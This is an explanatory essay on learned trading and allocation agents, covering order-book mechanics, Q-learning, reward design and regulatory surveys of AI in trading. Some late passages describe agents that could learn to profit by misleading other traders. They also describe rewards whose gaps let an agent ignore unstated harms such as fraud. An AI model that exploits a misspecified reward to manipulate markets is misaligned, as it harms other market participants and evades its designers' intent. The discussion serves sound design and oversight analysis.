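# How far designers specify the behaviour of learned trading and allocation agents

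## How a trading or allocation agent reaches a decision

A trading algorithm is a program that decides what to buy or sell in a financial market and places the orders. An allocation agent is a program that repeatedly decides who or what gets a scarce resource, such as warehouse stock or the nearest free taxi. The designer of either program is whoever sets its objective, inputs, permitted actions, limits or training. Often several parties share this role.

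In the early days of algorithmic trading, people wrote these programs in full from a trader's idea or a mathematical model. According to *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a 2022 study of Dutch firms by the AFM, the country's financial markets regulator, firms had by then spent about a decade adding artificial intelligence to their algorithms on a large scale, and the logic behind an order can now be beyond human understanding. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), pointed to the extended use of AI in algorithmic trading when it issued guidance to national supervisors in February. Following a single decision from start to finish helps show which part of an agent's behaviour a person wrote and which part came from data, but it requires some knowledge of how an exchange works.

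### The order book

Most exchanges run on an order book, the list of unfilled offers to buy and sell an asset at each price. A limit order trades only at the price the trader names or better, so it may wait a long time or never trade. A market order names no price and trades at once against the best offers available, which can mean a worse price for part of the order. *Understanding Order Types*, an investor bulletin by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the example of an investor who sends a market order for 1,000 shares priced at $3.00, gets 500 at that price and pays more for the other 500.

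Limit orders that cannot trade immediately rest in the order book. The highest price a buyer there will pay is the bid, the lowest price a seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) illustrates the matching rules with an order book for Microsoft shares. Orders at a better price trade first, and among orders at the same price the oldest trades first. Each trade happens at the resting order's price, so a large order that uses up the orders at one price gets a worse price at the next. Traders can cancel a resting order any time before it trades.

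A second type of program, the execution algorithm, exists because of large orders. It carries out an order that someone else has decided on, usually by splitting it up. If a pension fund decides to buy a million shares, for example, the execution algorithm chooses when to buy and how many shares to buy each time, so that the fund's own buying does not drive up the price. A trading algorithm also makes the investment decision. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) makes the same distinction between "investment decision algorithms" and "order execution algorithms", because the two may differ in their effect on an orderly market. Supervisors treat both as algorithms. ESMA's definition, as the law firm CMS summarises it in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, covers any computerised set of rules that autonomously determines even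 one parameter of an order.

### One decision from start to finish

An execution agent's goal is to finish an order at a good price. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, Cheridito and Weiss (2025) trained an agent in simulated markets to sell a fixed number of lots (units of the asset) before a deadline. They give a numerical example of one of its decisions.

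The agent has five lots left to sell, all resting in the book as limit orders, with one at 101, two at 102 and two at 103. Including these, the book holds sell orders for two lots at 101, five at 102 and six at 103. Buyers are bidding for three lots at 100.

The agent receives all this as a state, the description of the situation on which it bases its decision. The public part of the state consists of the bid and ask, the volumes at nearby prices, the recent flow of orders and cancellations, and the latest drift in price. The volumes matter because the price tends to rise after the book shows more waiting buyers than sellers. The private part consists of the time, the number of lots still to sell, and the price and queue position of each of the agent's own orders. Cheridito and Weiss chose every item in the state, and the agent cannot respond to anything they left out.

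The policy is the rule, written or learned, that picks an action in each state. In this agent it is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers. An action divides the remaining lots between an immediate market order, limit orders at several prices, and a reserve outside the book. The network takes the state as input and gives the centre of a probability distribution over these divisions. The program then draws a division at random from around that centre, so the same state can lead to different actions. In the illustration, the agent places 40% of its lots in a market order and 20% in limit orders at each of 101, 102 and 103.

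Forty per cent of five lots is two, so the program cancels one of its two orders at 102 and one of its two at 103, and sends a market order to sell two lots, which trade immediately at 100. At each price it cancels the order further back in the queue. Cheridito and Weiss wrote this in as a rule rather than leaving it to training, because they assumed that it is always better to give up the worse place.

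Then the other participants act. The agent's order at 101 is second in line behind someone else's single lot, so a market order to buy two lots would fill it. Whatever happens before the next decision, the agent receives a reward, the number that training tries to make as large as possible over time. Cheridito and Weiss defined it as the cash from sales in the interval, minus what the same lots would have fetched at the bid when the job began, divided by the number of lots at the start. Suppose the agent started with these five lots when the bid was 100, and the order at 101 does fill. It has sold three lots for 301 against a benchmark of 300, so the reward is 1/5, or 0.2. If the bid had started at 102, the same three sales would have earned (301 − 306)/5, or −1. The benchmark shifts the scores without changing which policy is best, because the program sells any leftover lots by market order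 at the deadline, so the whole position is always sold. Cheridito and Weiss found that training went faster with the benchmark.

### Rules, models and learning

A policy can come about in three ways. The oldest is for a person to write it. A common execution rule, which banks and hedge funds use as a standard, divides the order into equal blocks and sends one block per interval. Written rules can also respond to the state. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof* (spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel before they fill, usually to move the price), wrote an honest policy for a simulated stock trader that sees only yes-or-no conditions:

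- If the agent holds no stock, the price is below what recent trading suggests is reasonable, and it has no open orders, buy at whatever price is available.
- If it holds stock, a sale would beat its profit target, and it has no open orders, sell.
- If it has an open order, cancel it.
- Otherwise do nothing.

Four conditions make sixteen possible situations. Anyone with a pencil can work out what this agent will do in all of them.

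A designer can also derive a policy from a mathematical model, by writing down assumptions about how prices move and react to trades and then solving for the best action. The standard model for execution, due to Almgren and Chriss, assumes among other things that the price moves against the trader in proportion to the size of each trade. Buying x shares at once then raises the price of each of those shares by an amount proportional to x, so the extra cost is proportional to x². Splitting ten shares into two blocks of five gives 25 + 25 = 50 units of extra cost, while splitting them into eight and two gives 64 + 4 = 68. Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* that, for a trader who cares only about average cost, this model gives exactly the equal-block schedule that others use as a rule of thumb. Deriving the schedule also makes its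 assumptions explicit, so that others can check them.

The assumptions can fail. Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the spread between the two prices. They have formulas of this sort for setting those prices, which assume that order flow is statistically steady. Lillo (2026) reports in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* that market makers using these formulas lose money when the flow switches between regimes, as real order flow appears to do.

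The third way is to learn the policy. Espana and colleagues gave an agent 600 simulated seconds to buy 25 shares, with a decision every 25 seconds. Its state consisted of the time, the number of shares, the ask price, and the volumes at the bid and the ask. It could buy none, half or all of the shares on offer at the ask. Its reward was the saving against the starting price on each share bought, less a penalty for every share still missing at the end. They did not specify a buying schedule. After about 500,000 practice runs, the agent's buying looked almost like equal blocks when averaged over many runs, but single runs differed widely because it finished early when sellers were plentiful and otherwise waited for better conditions. Over 20,000 test runs, its average cost above the starting price was 0.259, against 0.365 for equal blocks and 0.342 for the best of several fixed rules that bought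 a set fraction of the shares on offer. Its results also varied more from run to than those of the fixed-fraction rules. The tests used the same simulator as the practice, so they are good evidence that the agent learned to buy well in the simulator but weaker evidence about a real exchange.

Learned agents rely on assumptions too. Lillo also trained a market maker, which beat a leading formula at every level of risk while the simulated order flow stayed steady. Under persistent one-sided flow it suffered large losses, like any strategy trained only on steady conditions. It became profitable again after a person thought to add two more signals to the state, one of them an estimate of whether the direction of the flow had changed.

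### Predicting and choosing

The word "learned" covers two different things. The first is supervised learning, in which a program fits a model to past examples with known answers. In one of the AFM's examples, a firm wants to predict whether a share price will be higher one second from now. Past price records contain the answer for every second, so the program can compare its predictions with what happened and adjust the weight on each input until the errors shrink. The model outputs only a prediction, so a person still has to write the rule that turns it into a trade, such as sending a buy order if the model predicts a rise.

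In reinforcement learning, the program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. The AFM imagines a market maker whose program can place a buy order at any of a hundred price levels. In training, the fifth-best level contributed most to profitable runs when the order book was in a certain state, so the program bids at that level in that state. The programmer supplied the hundred levels without knowing which one the program would choose. The AFM's terms for the two cases are "implicitly" and "explicitly" machine-learning-based. The firms that the AFM surveyed in 2022 relied almost entirely on supervised learning and did not use reinforcement learning, though the AFM warned that its sample was limited and that its findings could quickly become outdated.

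The agent has to learn by trial and error because nobody can tell it the correct action in each situation. A price history shows what followed the orders people actually sent, but not how the market would have reacted to a larger order or to none, so Espana and colleagues needed a simulator. Because the correct actions are unknown, the agent also has to try actions that look poor, in case they are not. Their agent began by choosing every action at random, and the share of random actions fell to one in a hundred over the first 3% of training.

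### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Byrd considers probably the most common way to learn a policy without first building a model of the environment, keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. The value, Q, is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes the action now and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. For a trader with the four conditions and four actions of Byrd's honest policy, the estimates would fit in a table of sixteen rows and four columns. After each step the program corrects one entry:

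new Q = Q + α(r + γ·max Q′ − Q)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and max Q′ is the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far a single experience can shift the estimate.

Suppose a selling agent estimates the value of "sell half now" in its present state at 10. It sells half, receives a reward of 4, and arrives in a state where the best action has an estimated value of 20. With γ at 0.9, this experience implies a value of 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, 12 more than the old estimate. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to 11.2. If the same thing happened again, it would rise to 12.28, and with enough repetition it would approach 22.

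The designer chose the 0.1 and the 0.9. The agent learned the 10 and the 20 through earlier updates, beginning from starting values the designer entered. The market determined the sale price, and the designer wrote the formula that converted the sale into a reward of 4. The designer also listed the actions over which the maximum is taken. These choices can change whether the same event raises or lowers the agent's estimate. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the same sale gives 10 + 0.1 × (4 − 10) = 9.4. The estimate falls, and the agent becomes less likely to sell in that state again.

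Tables become impractical once the state contains prices and volumes, because there are too many combinations to list. Espana and colleagues replaced the table with a five-layer neural network, trained with a version of the same update and γ set to 0.995. The network is harder to read than a table of 64 numbers, where a reader can look up any entry, because its individual weights mean very little by themselves.

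The split between written and learned behaviour matters for oversight because a reviewer can read a written rule before it runs, but can generally discover learned behaviour only by running the agent and watching it. In either case, the European Commission's regulation requires firms to have testing methods which ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". Firms can only do this if they have worked out what behaviour they intend.

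### The same parts outside finance

The same update can be used outside markets, because nothing in it refers to them. For a warehouse-ordering agent, the state might be the stock on the shelves, the deliveries on their way and recent sales. The action is the quantity to order today, and the reward might be sales income minus the costs of storage and of running out. The outcome depends on what customers buy before the next decision. For a ride-dispatch agent, the state is a map of free cars and waiting passengers, and the action is to pair a car with a passenger. The reward might rise with each fare and fall with each minute of waiting. Cheridito and Weiss say their method can be used for any dynamic allocation task. Their agent divides its remaining lots among several prices, and the same mathematics could divide a fleet of cars among the districts of a city.

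## Listing what is written and what is learned

A reviewer can find out how much of an agent its designer specified by going through eight items: the objective, the inputs, the action set (the moves the agent can make), the hard limits, the learning method, the training data, the retraining schedule and the rules of the market. For each item, the reviewer asks who set it, whether learning can change it, and what behaviour it rules out.

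### Filling in the list

A large trading system can have several learned parts, and each needs its own list of what is written and what is learned. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry body that sets standards for wholesale financial markets, describes an imaginary currency dealer whose system works in layers. A language model turns news into numerical signals, which other models use to predict prices and what clients will want. A reinforcement-learning program then adjusts the dealer's prices and decides how to execute trades. Finally, written checks block any order that breaks the limits on price, size or position.

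The person who set an item may work for another company, such as a data vendor that supplies inputs or a software firm that supplies whole models. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, describes a 2026 survey of firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of the AI systems they got from outside suppliers, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Those figures cover all kinds of AI, and trading is a small part of that, but a trading firm that lacked this understanding would have to leave some entries blank until the supplier answered.

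The developers can test whether learning can change an item by retraining the agent on different data and comparing the two versions. An item is learned if training altered it and written if only a person can edit it. The comparison works only if each version behaves the same way every time it runs in the same conditions, which FMSB treats as a minimum for validating any model. Cheridito and Weiss's agent picks its orders partly at random, so a reviewer would also need the program's random numbers to replay its decisions.

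The list should separate items that rule out behaviour from items that only discourage it. Espana and colleagues penalise their agent for missing shares, but it can still end up short if waiting saves more than the penalty takes away. The penalty therefore belongs under the objective. Market rules also differ in what they prevent. An exchange's computers reject an order at a price between two permitted steps, so no agent can trade there. The law against spoofing does not stop any order from reaching the book, so people have to build that prohibition into the action set or the limits, or watch for violations.

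A list describes one version of an agent, so it needs a date. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) proposes that firms using self-learning algorithms record at least every model version, retraining, change to the objective and human intervention. With those records, a reviewer can work out which list applied on the day of a suspicious trade.

### Two agents side by side

The table below applies the list to two invented examples, a market maker and an execution agent. The market maker is of the kind the AFM studied. It uses a model with a thousand inputs to predict a share's price one second ahead. Following a written rule, it offers to buy 100 shares at one cent below the prediction and to sell 100 at one cent above it, and it replaces both orders whenever the prediction changes. The execution agent is the one Espana and colleagues studied, which has 600 seconds to buy 25 shares, but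 here we suppose that a broker is using it on a real exchange.

| Item | Price-predicting market maker | Reinforcement-learning execution agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The developers told the model to make its prediction errors small. Learning cannot change this. It rules nothing out. | The developers wrote the reward: savings on the starting price, less a penalty for missing shares. Learning cannot change it. It rules nothing out. |
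| Inputs | The developers chose a thousand measurements of the order book. Learning can ignore one but cannot add one. This rules out any direct response to news. | The developers chose the time, the number of shares, the ask price and the volumes at the bid and ask. Learning can ignore one but cannot add one. This rules out any response to orders deeper in the book. |
| Action set | The developers wrote the quoting rule. Learning affects only the price and timing of the orders. The rule excludes orders over 100 shares and bids above the model's own prediction. | The developers listed three moves: buy none, half or all of the shares on offer at the ask. Learning picks among them. The list excludes selling and leaving orders in the book. |
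| Hard limits | The risk department capped the position and set a permitted price range, in a separate program. Learning cannot touch either. They exclude bids far from the market price. | The client fixed the total and the broker's risk department set a permitted price range. Learning cannot touch either. They exclude buying a 26th share. |
| Learning method | The developers chose supervised learning. It changes the weight on each input. It excludes adjusting those weights according to trading profit. | The developers chose Q-learning with a neural network. It changes the estimated value of every move. It excludes very little. |
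| Training data | The exchange supplied past records. Learning cannot change them. They exclude nothing, and behaviour in conditions missing from them is a guess. | The developers supplied a simulator. Learning cannot change its rules, but the agent's own moves affect what it sees there. It excludes nothing on a real exchange. |
| Retraining | The developers recalculate the weights every night. Any prediction can change, and with it any order. | The broker stopped training before release. This excludes changes to the policy until someone installs a new version. |
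| Market rules | The exchange set the price steps and order types, and its computers enforce them. Lawmakers banned manipulation, but the ban blocks no order. | The same rules apply. |

More of the execution agent's behaviour is learned, because a person wrote the market maker's quoting rule but nobody wrote a buying schedule for the execution agent. The execution agent cannot spoof, because it never leaves an order waiting in the book, whereas the market maker places and cancels orders all day. The execution agent's policy will also be the same next month, while the market maker's weights will have changed about thirty times. How an agent learned is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it could do, unless the reviewer also looks at its actions and its retraining.

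The limits matter most where a written rule depends on a learned number. Suppose the share trades at $100 and faulty data push the prediction to $150. The quoting rule works as written and bids $149.99. Only a separate program, which enforces the permitted price range, stops the order. FMSB reports that trading firms place such controls outside the AI.

### The AFM's code example

The AFM's distinction between implicit and explicit machine learning concerns the action set and the learning method. The AFM explains it with a very short program, given here in slightly edited form:

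```
if price_higher_in_one_second(x):
    send_buy_order(x)
```

These two lines do not show whether the program uses machine learning, because that depends on how the function in the first line makes its prediction. In one version, experienced traders agree on a few signs that the price will rise and set a threshold for each. For instance, the function predicts a further rise if the price has gone up by more than 1% over the past ten seconds. In the other version, the function is a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. The AFM's example has 1,000 inputs, some of them combinations of others.

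A sum above zero means that a rise is more likely than not. Suppose the model had only two inputs, the surplus of waiting buyers over sellers (now 2) and the recent price trend (now −1). With weights of 0.4 and 0.9, the sum is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the program does nothing. If retraining raises the first weight to 0.5 and both lines of code stay the same, the sum becomes 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the program buys in the same market.

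The AFM calls a trading algorithm of this sort implicitly machine-learning-based, because it uses a model's output at one well-defined stage and a person wrote the rest. In an explicitly machine-learning-based algorithm, the model largely is the trading algorithm:

```
state = read_market()
take_best_action(state)
```

The programmer has supplied the possible actions, but no line of code pairs a market condition with an order. A reviewer can classify an agent by searching for such a line. FMSB makes much the same distinction between AI used as an "input module" and AI that is part of the "system logic", such as a program that chooses which exchange to send an order to.

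The AFM introduced its terms because it kept getting misleading answers. A firm might say no when asked if it used machine learning in its trading, because its models only made predictions and placed no orders. The same firm might say yes when asked if its trading algorithms used a price or volatility estimate that came from machine learning. Readers of surveys on AI in trading should therefore check which question the firms were answering.

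### What the AFM found in 2022

For its 2022 investigation, published in 2023, the AFM gave the firms a questionnaire and then interviewed their specialists. Between 80% and 100% of the firms' trading algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component. Most were implicit. The models ranged from simple regressions to neural networks and predicted prices from hundreds or thousands of inputs. Many inputs were variations on one measurement, such as the balance of buyers and sellers over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds. The firms updated the weights regularly. For options, they relied less on learned prices but still used machine learning to set quantities such as volatility.

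The firms hard-coded the actions that followed a prediction, namely sending, changing or cancelling an order. None of them used reinforcement learning, but most thought it might become promising.

These findings come from four firms, according to *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, the AFM news item that accompanied the study. All four were major proprietary traders, meaning they trade with their own money, and the AFM chose the sector partly because it is at the cutting edge. They traded at high frequency, mostly as market makers or by exploiting small price differences between markets. The AFM said they were not representative of even high-frequency trading as a whole.

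The study also left out execution algorithms, so its finding of no reinforcement learning does not cover agents like those of Espana and colleagues or Cheridito and Weiss. The AFM itself expected that firms elsewhere in algorithmic trading were already using reinforcement learning.

### The evidence since then

Nobody appears to have repeated the AFM's count. Its 2026 report cites the earlier study as evidence that machine learning is widespread in algorithmic trading, but gives no new percentage. It discusses self-learning execution algorithms, which can adjust how fast and how aggressively they trade as conditions change, but does not name the firms that run them or estimate how many there are. It describes fully autonomous trading by AI agents as "not widespread". Some of its background sources are trade-press articles, including one on a software company's launch of an AI system for routing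 orders.

FMSB spoke to practitioners at its member firms and found that AI most often supplies an input, such as a price forecast or a measure of how easily an asset will trade. It also found AI used in the system logic to choose trading venues or split large orders, and noted that many such systems were running at scale before the recent advances in AI. Two of FMSB's case studies involve reinforcement learning, but both are illustrations rather than accounts of real firms. The members who supplied these observations have an interest in showing that existing controls are enough. The review is much more useful for understanding how firms arrange their systems than for judging how common each arrangement is.

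Firms were using machine learning to split orders before either report appeared. An earlier ESMA paper, as Global Trading summarised it, found that some brokers and large investors had built models for this purpose. The Trade's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders* gives ESMA's explanation that brokers on thin margins need to know how far an order will move the price, which is hard to estimate when there are few similar past trades. But a written schedule can use a model's estimate of this effect, so these reports do not show that anyone had used reinforcement learning to set the schedule itself.

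Official surveys do not provide the numbers needed here. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports that 728 firms in the EU described 836 uses of AI, in operation or in development. Only ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, together less than 2% of the total. These low counts do not show that the AFM exaggerated, because a third of the firms had ten employees or fewer, only eight were Dutch, and a firm that runs hundreds of algorithms on one kind of model might report a single use. Some firms may also have left out their price predictors, for the reason the AFM found.

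The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October, found that 86% of 196 firms used AI. Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). Eighty per cent of those had deployed AI agents, mainly to support decisions that people made and carried out. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to perform tasks such as executing trades, even counting planned uses. In the trade press, Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) also describes AI's use in autonomous trading and execution as limited.

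Such surveys may use "AI agent" to mean something other than the kind of program that Espana and colleagues built. ESMA defines the term as a language model with access to outside tools. If the British firms understood it the same way, a bank could run a reinforcement-learning execution algorithm on every order and truthfully answer that none of its AI agents executed trades.

Banks' own accounts are the most direct evidence of reinforcement learning in live markets. RBC, with its Aiden system, and JPMorgan have both described using it to execute orders. A bank can have people choose what to buy and let a learned execution policy choose the timing and price. These accounts therefore need not conflict with 凤凰网's report, which draws on the *Financial Times*, that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

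The banks' accounts make it likely that explicit agents have reached live trading. They are weaker evidence of how much those agents decide, because a bank that sells execution to clients has a reason to overstate the learned part. The AFM lists exaggerated claims about AI among the risks to investors and notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has already reprimanded companies for them. A bank could show how much its agent decides by publishing the agent's action set, its hard limits and the share of client orders that the learned policy handles. Without such details, the best-documented kind of learned trading agent is still the price predictor with a written trading rule.

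### How much the written rule settles

One could object that such an agent is not largely hand-written, because if a model with a thousand inputs determines when to buy, the hand-written instruction to buy specifies very little of the agent's behaviour. The AFM acknowledges this in a footnote. It says one could argue that prediction is so basic to the decision that replacing a trader's rule of thumb with a learned model fundamentally changes the logic. One could also argue that the logic stays the same and only the prediction changes. The AFM adopts the second view for its study without defending it.

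Byrd's honest trader, which has four conditions and sixteen possible situations, can be used to count how many policies a designer leaves open. If a person writes the whole policy, only one is possible. If the person writes "buy if the model predicts a rise, otherwise do nothing" and leaves the prediction to learning, the agent may buy or not buy in each of the sixteen situations, which allows 2¹⁶, or 65,536, policies. The choice of model can reduce this number. A logistic regression that only weighs the four conditions can produce 1,882 of these policies. Adding combinations of conditions as inputs, as in the AFM's example, makes the rest possible.

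The objection is stronger than it first appears, because a reinforcement-learning agent whose only moves are "buy" and "do nothing" has the same 65,536 possible policies as the system with the written rule. The rule and the short list of moves both exclude selling. If all that matters is what the agent could end up doing, implicit and explicit machine learning do not differ here.

Training changes the predictor's weights only to reduce its errors in predicting the price. If buying at a certain moment happens to make money by misleading other traders, the profit has no effect on those weights. In reinforcement learning, the same profit raises the estimated value of buying at that moment, and the agent becomes more likely to do it again.

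The written rule also gives each order a reason that someone can check. If the program bought because the model predicted a rise, anyone can check whether the price had risen one second later. FMSB points out that although it may be hard to say which inputs produced a forecast, its accuracy can be measured afterwards. A single move by a reinforcement-learning agent cannot be checked this way, because there is no known right answer to compare it with.

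The objection is right about timing, because the written rule leaves open when and how often the agent trades. The AFM warns that a trader can exploit this by placing misleading orders that shift the prediction and trigger the rule, and that the firm may take longer to notice because the model has so many overlapping inputs. The AFM's preferred view is still reasonable as long as the model's only target is an accurate price. But a firm can abandon that target without changing the code. If it trains ten versions of the predictor every night and keeps the one that made the most money, it is selecting for profit, and it may keep a version that makes money by misleading other traders.

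## Setting the objective

For some tasks, the designer's choice of objective fully determines the policy, leaving nothing to learn. A well-known example is selling a large holding of shares before a deadline. Selling quickly pushes the price down, but waiting risks a fall for other reasons. Bertsimas and Lo (1998) defined best execution as the strategy with the lowest expected cost. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, added the risk of waiting to the objective, which changed the best schedule.

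### A schedule derived from the objective

Almgren and Chriss look for the schedule that minimises

expected cost + λ × variance of the cost

where λ, the risk aversion, sets how much extra cost the seller will accept for a more predictable result. They assume that the price moves at random with no trend, apart from the impact of the seller's own trades. Part of that impact may be permanent, but in this model the permanent part costs the same under every schedule. The solution gives the number of shares still held at time t:

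x(t) = X · sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT)

X is the starting number of shares, T is the deadline, and sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The urgency κ is √(λσ²/η), where σ measures how much the price fluctuates and η measures how expensive it is to trade fast. Quadrupling the seller's risk aversion λ therefore doubles the urgency.

If the seller has 1,000,000 shares to sell over five periods and no risk aversion, the formula gives equal sales in each period. The table shows this schedule alongside the one for κT = 2.

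| Period | Sold with no risk aversion | Sold with κT = 2 | Left afterwards with κT = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 345,000 | 655,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 239,000 | 416,000 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 171,000 | 245,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 132,000 | 113,000 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 113,000 | 0 |

The extra cost of a sale grows with the square of its size, so the hurried schedule costs about 18% more than equal sales. In return, the variance of the result falls by about 44%, because the seller holds fewer shares while the price moves. In the journal version of the paper, *Optimal execution of portfolio transactions*, Almgren and Chriss use the term "efficient frontier" for the set of schedules that cost least at each level of risk. The designer picks a point on it by choosing λ.

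Someone still has to estimate σ and η from data. A learned model could supply both numbers, and the formula would still turn them into a schedule. A written trading rule that takes a learned price prediction as input works the same way.

### Giving a learning agent the same objective

A reinforcement-learning agent needs a reward after each step, but variance measures the spread of many results and can't be calculated from a single sale. For a schedule fixed in advance, however, the variance is the sum, over all periods, of σ² times the square of the number of shares still held. The designer can therefore give the agent a penalty in each period equal to the extra cost of that period's sale plus λσ² times the square of the number of shares still held.

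If the agent trains in a simulator that obeys the model's assumptions, it should learn the model's schedule. With κT = 2, it should sell about 35% of its shares in the first period, then 36%, 41% and 54% of what remains, and everything left in the fifth. Adding the order book to its state should make no difference, because in that simulator the book contains no information about later prices or costs. If the agent still follows a different schedule, it has not finished learning or its developers have made a mistake. The model is a useful test because it gives developers the right answer in advance, which they rarely have. Spooner's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Trading and Reinforcement Learning*, used equal sales as the benchmark for learned selling policies.

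The agent should depart from the schedule when the assumptions fail in a way it can observe. Espana and colleagues' reward contained no penalty for risk, so the model's schedule is equal blocks. Their agent departed from equal blocks in individual runs because it could observe when sellers were plentiful, which the model cannot take into account. The missing penalty may also help explain why the agent's results were less steady than those of the fixed-fraction rules.

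Some departures from the formula are mistakes. The simulator may contain a pattern that real markets lack, or the action set may rule out the best schedule. Espana and colleagues' agent had only three moves, so it could have followed an exact schedule of equal blocks only if the order book happened to allow it. A reviewer cannot tell from the schedule alone whether a departure is sensible, but the developers can remove the suspected pattern from the simulator, retrain the agent and see whether it goes back to the formula.

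### Changing only the reward

A market maker can make money by earning the spread or by holding shares that happen to rise. A reward based only on profit doesn't distinguish between the two, although the firm may want the first and regard the second as gambling. In *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner, Fearnley, Savani and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of changing how the reward counts these two sources of profit while keeping the rest of the agent the same.

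They rebuilt the order books of ten European shares from eight months of records from 2010. The agent could choose among nine pairs of buying and selling prices, or trade its way out of its position with a market order. Each of its limit orders was for 1,000 shares, and its position could not exceed 10,000 shares in either direction. Spooner and colleagues compared three rewards:

- Plain profit, which is the gain from trading at better prices than the mid-price (halfway between the bid and the ask), plus the change in value of the shares held.
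- Symmetric damping, which removes a fraction η of both gains and losses on the shares held. (This η has nothing to do with the one in the selling model.)
- Asymmetric damping, which removes the same fraction of the gains but leaves the losses in full.

Suppose the agent has earned 20 from the spread and holds 2,000 shares. If the price rises by 0.05, the shares gain 100 and the plain reward is 120. With η at 0.6, both damped rewards are 60. If the price falls by 0.05 instead, the plain and asymmetric rewards are both −80, and the symmetric one is −20. Under asymmetric damping, holding a position that is equally likely to gain or lose the same amount therefore lowers the agent's expected reward.

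With little or no asymmetric damping, the agent trading HSBC shares built up large one-sided positions. When the damping factor η reached about 0.1, it switched to small positions close to zero. Spooner and colleagues measured profit in multiples of the average spread. On that scale, the plain-profit agent lost about 125,000 a day on HSBC shares, with a standard deviation of about 1.55 million. With asymmetric damping at 0.6, the agent gained about 139,000 a day, with a standard deviation of 106,000. With symmetric damping, it still lost 118,000 a day, and its results varied more than those of the plain-profit agent.

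HSBC was a favourable case. Asymmetric damping made daily results steadier for all ten shares, but it raised average profit for only five and lowered it for the rest. The tests also replayed recorded market data, so other traders could not react to the agent's orders.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from a better objective. The plain-profit agent's training was unstable, and Spooner and colleagues thought that large swings in the value of its position might have masked the small, steady gains from the spread. If so, damping helped partly by making the reward easier to learn from, and a better learning method might have done as well with plain profit as the reward.

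A more recent experiment separates the two effects. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) adds the change in the market value of the agent's holdings to each reward, a technique called potential-based reward shaping. Suppose the agent buys one lot at 100, the mid-price moves to 101 and then 103, and the agent sells at 103. Cash alone would give rewards of −100, 0 and 103. Adding the change in value makes them 1, 2 and 0. Both sets of rewards add up to 3, so the best policy is the same, but the agent gets feedback much sooner on whether buying was a good idea.

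Cheridito and Weiss also subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the position, and this does change which policy is best. They trained the same agent with and without the penalty in three simulated markets, at two order sizes, using the same penalty coefficient throughout. In all six comparisons the penalty lowered both the average profit and its standard deviation. In a market where other traders ordered at random, it cut the small-order agent's average profit by 24% and the standard deviation by 66%. In a market that also contained traders who followed trends in the order book, it cut the large-order agent's average profit by 3% and the standard deviation by 21%. They conclude that a fixed penalty may control positions poorly when order flow depends on the state of the book, and they suggest one that adapts to the market.

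Other researchers have kept the basic idea. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that rewards based only on profit can produce ineffective and unstable agents, and that an inventory penalty can raise profit. This differs from Cheridito and Weiss's result, probably because their agent already learned well without the penalty. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (October 2026) still used Spooner and colleagues' damped reward as its baseline.

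### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Spooner and colleagues could correct their reward because they knew what was missing and could measure it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that designers will usually leave something out of a reward function, which it compares to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every situation, and economists have long held that nobody can write one.

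A trading agent's reward may be incomplete for several reasons. The designer may not foresee a situation, such as a halt in trading halfway through an order. Covering every situation takes time and money. Some things that matter are too hard to measure, such as whether other traders still trust the firm. The designer may also leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it after learning more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in the reward are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

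Employment contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because the worker knows that breaking it could mean paying for it or losing the job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. A human trader told to sell at the best price also knows that the instruction does not permit fraud. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that any robust solution will need agents that can consult outside rules and norms as people do. The law binds the firm that uses a trading agent, but the agent takes the law into account only if someone designs it to.

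Economists also argue that when only part of a job is easy to measure, it can be better to reward that part less. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect everything the tests leave out, so a fixed salary can work better. For an execution agent, this could mean counting savings only up to a certain amount, so that it gains nothing by neglecting things nobody measures to save the last fraction of a cent. The drawback is a worse price on some orders.

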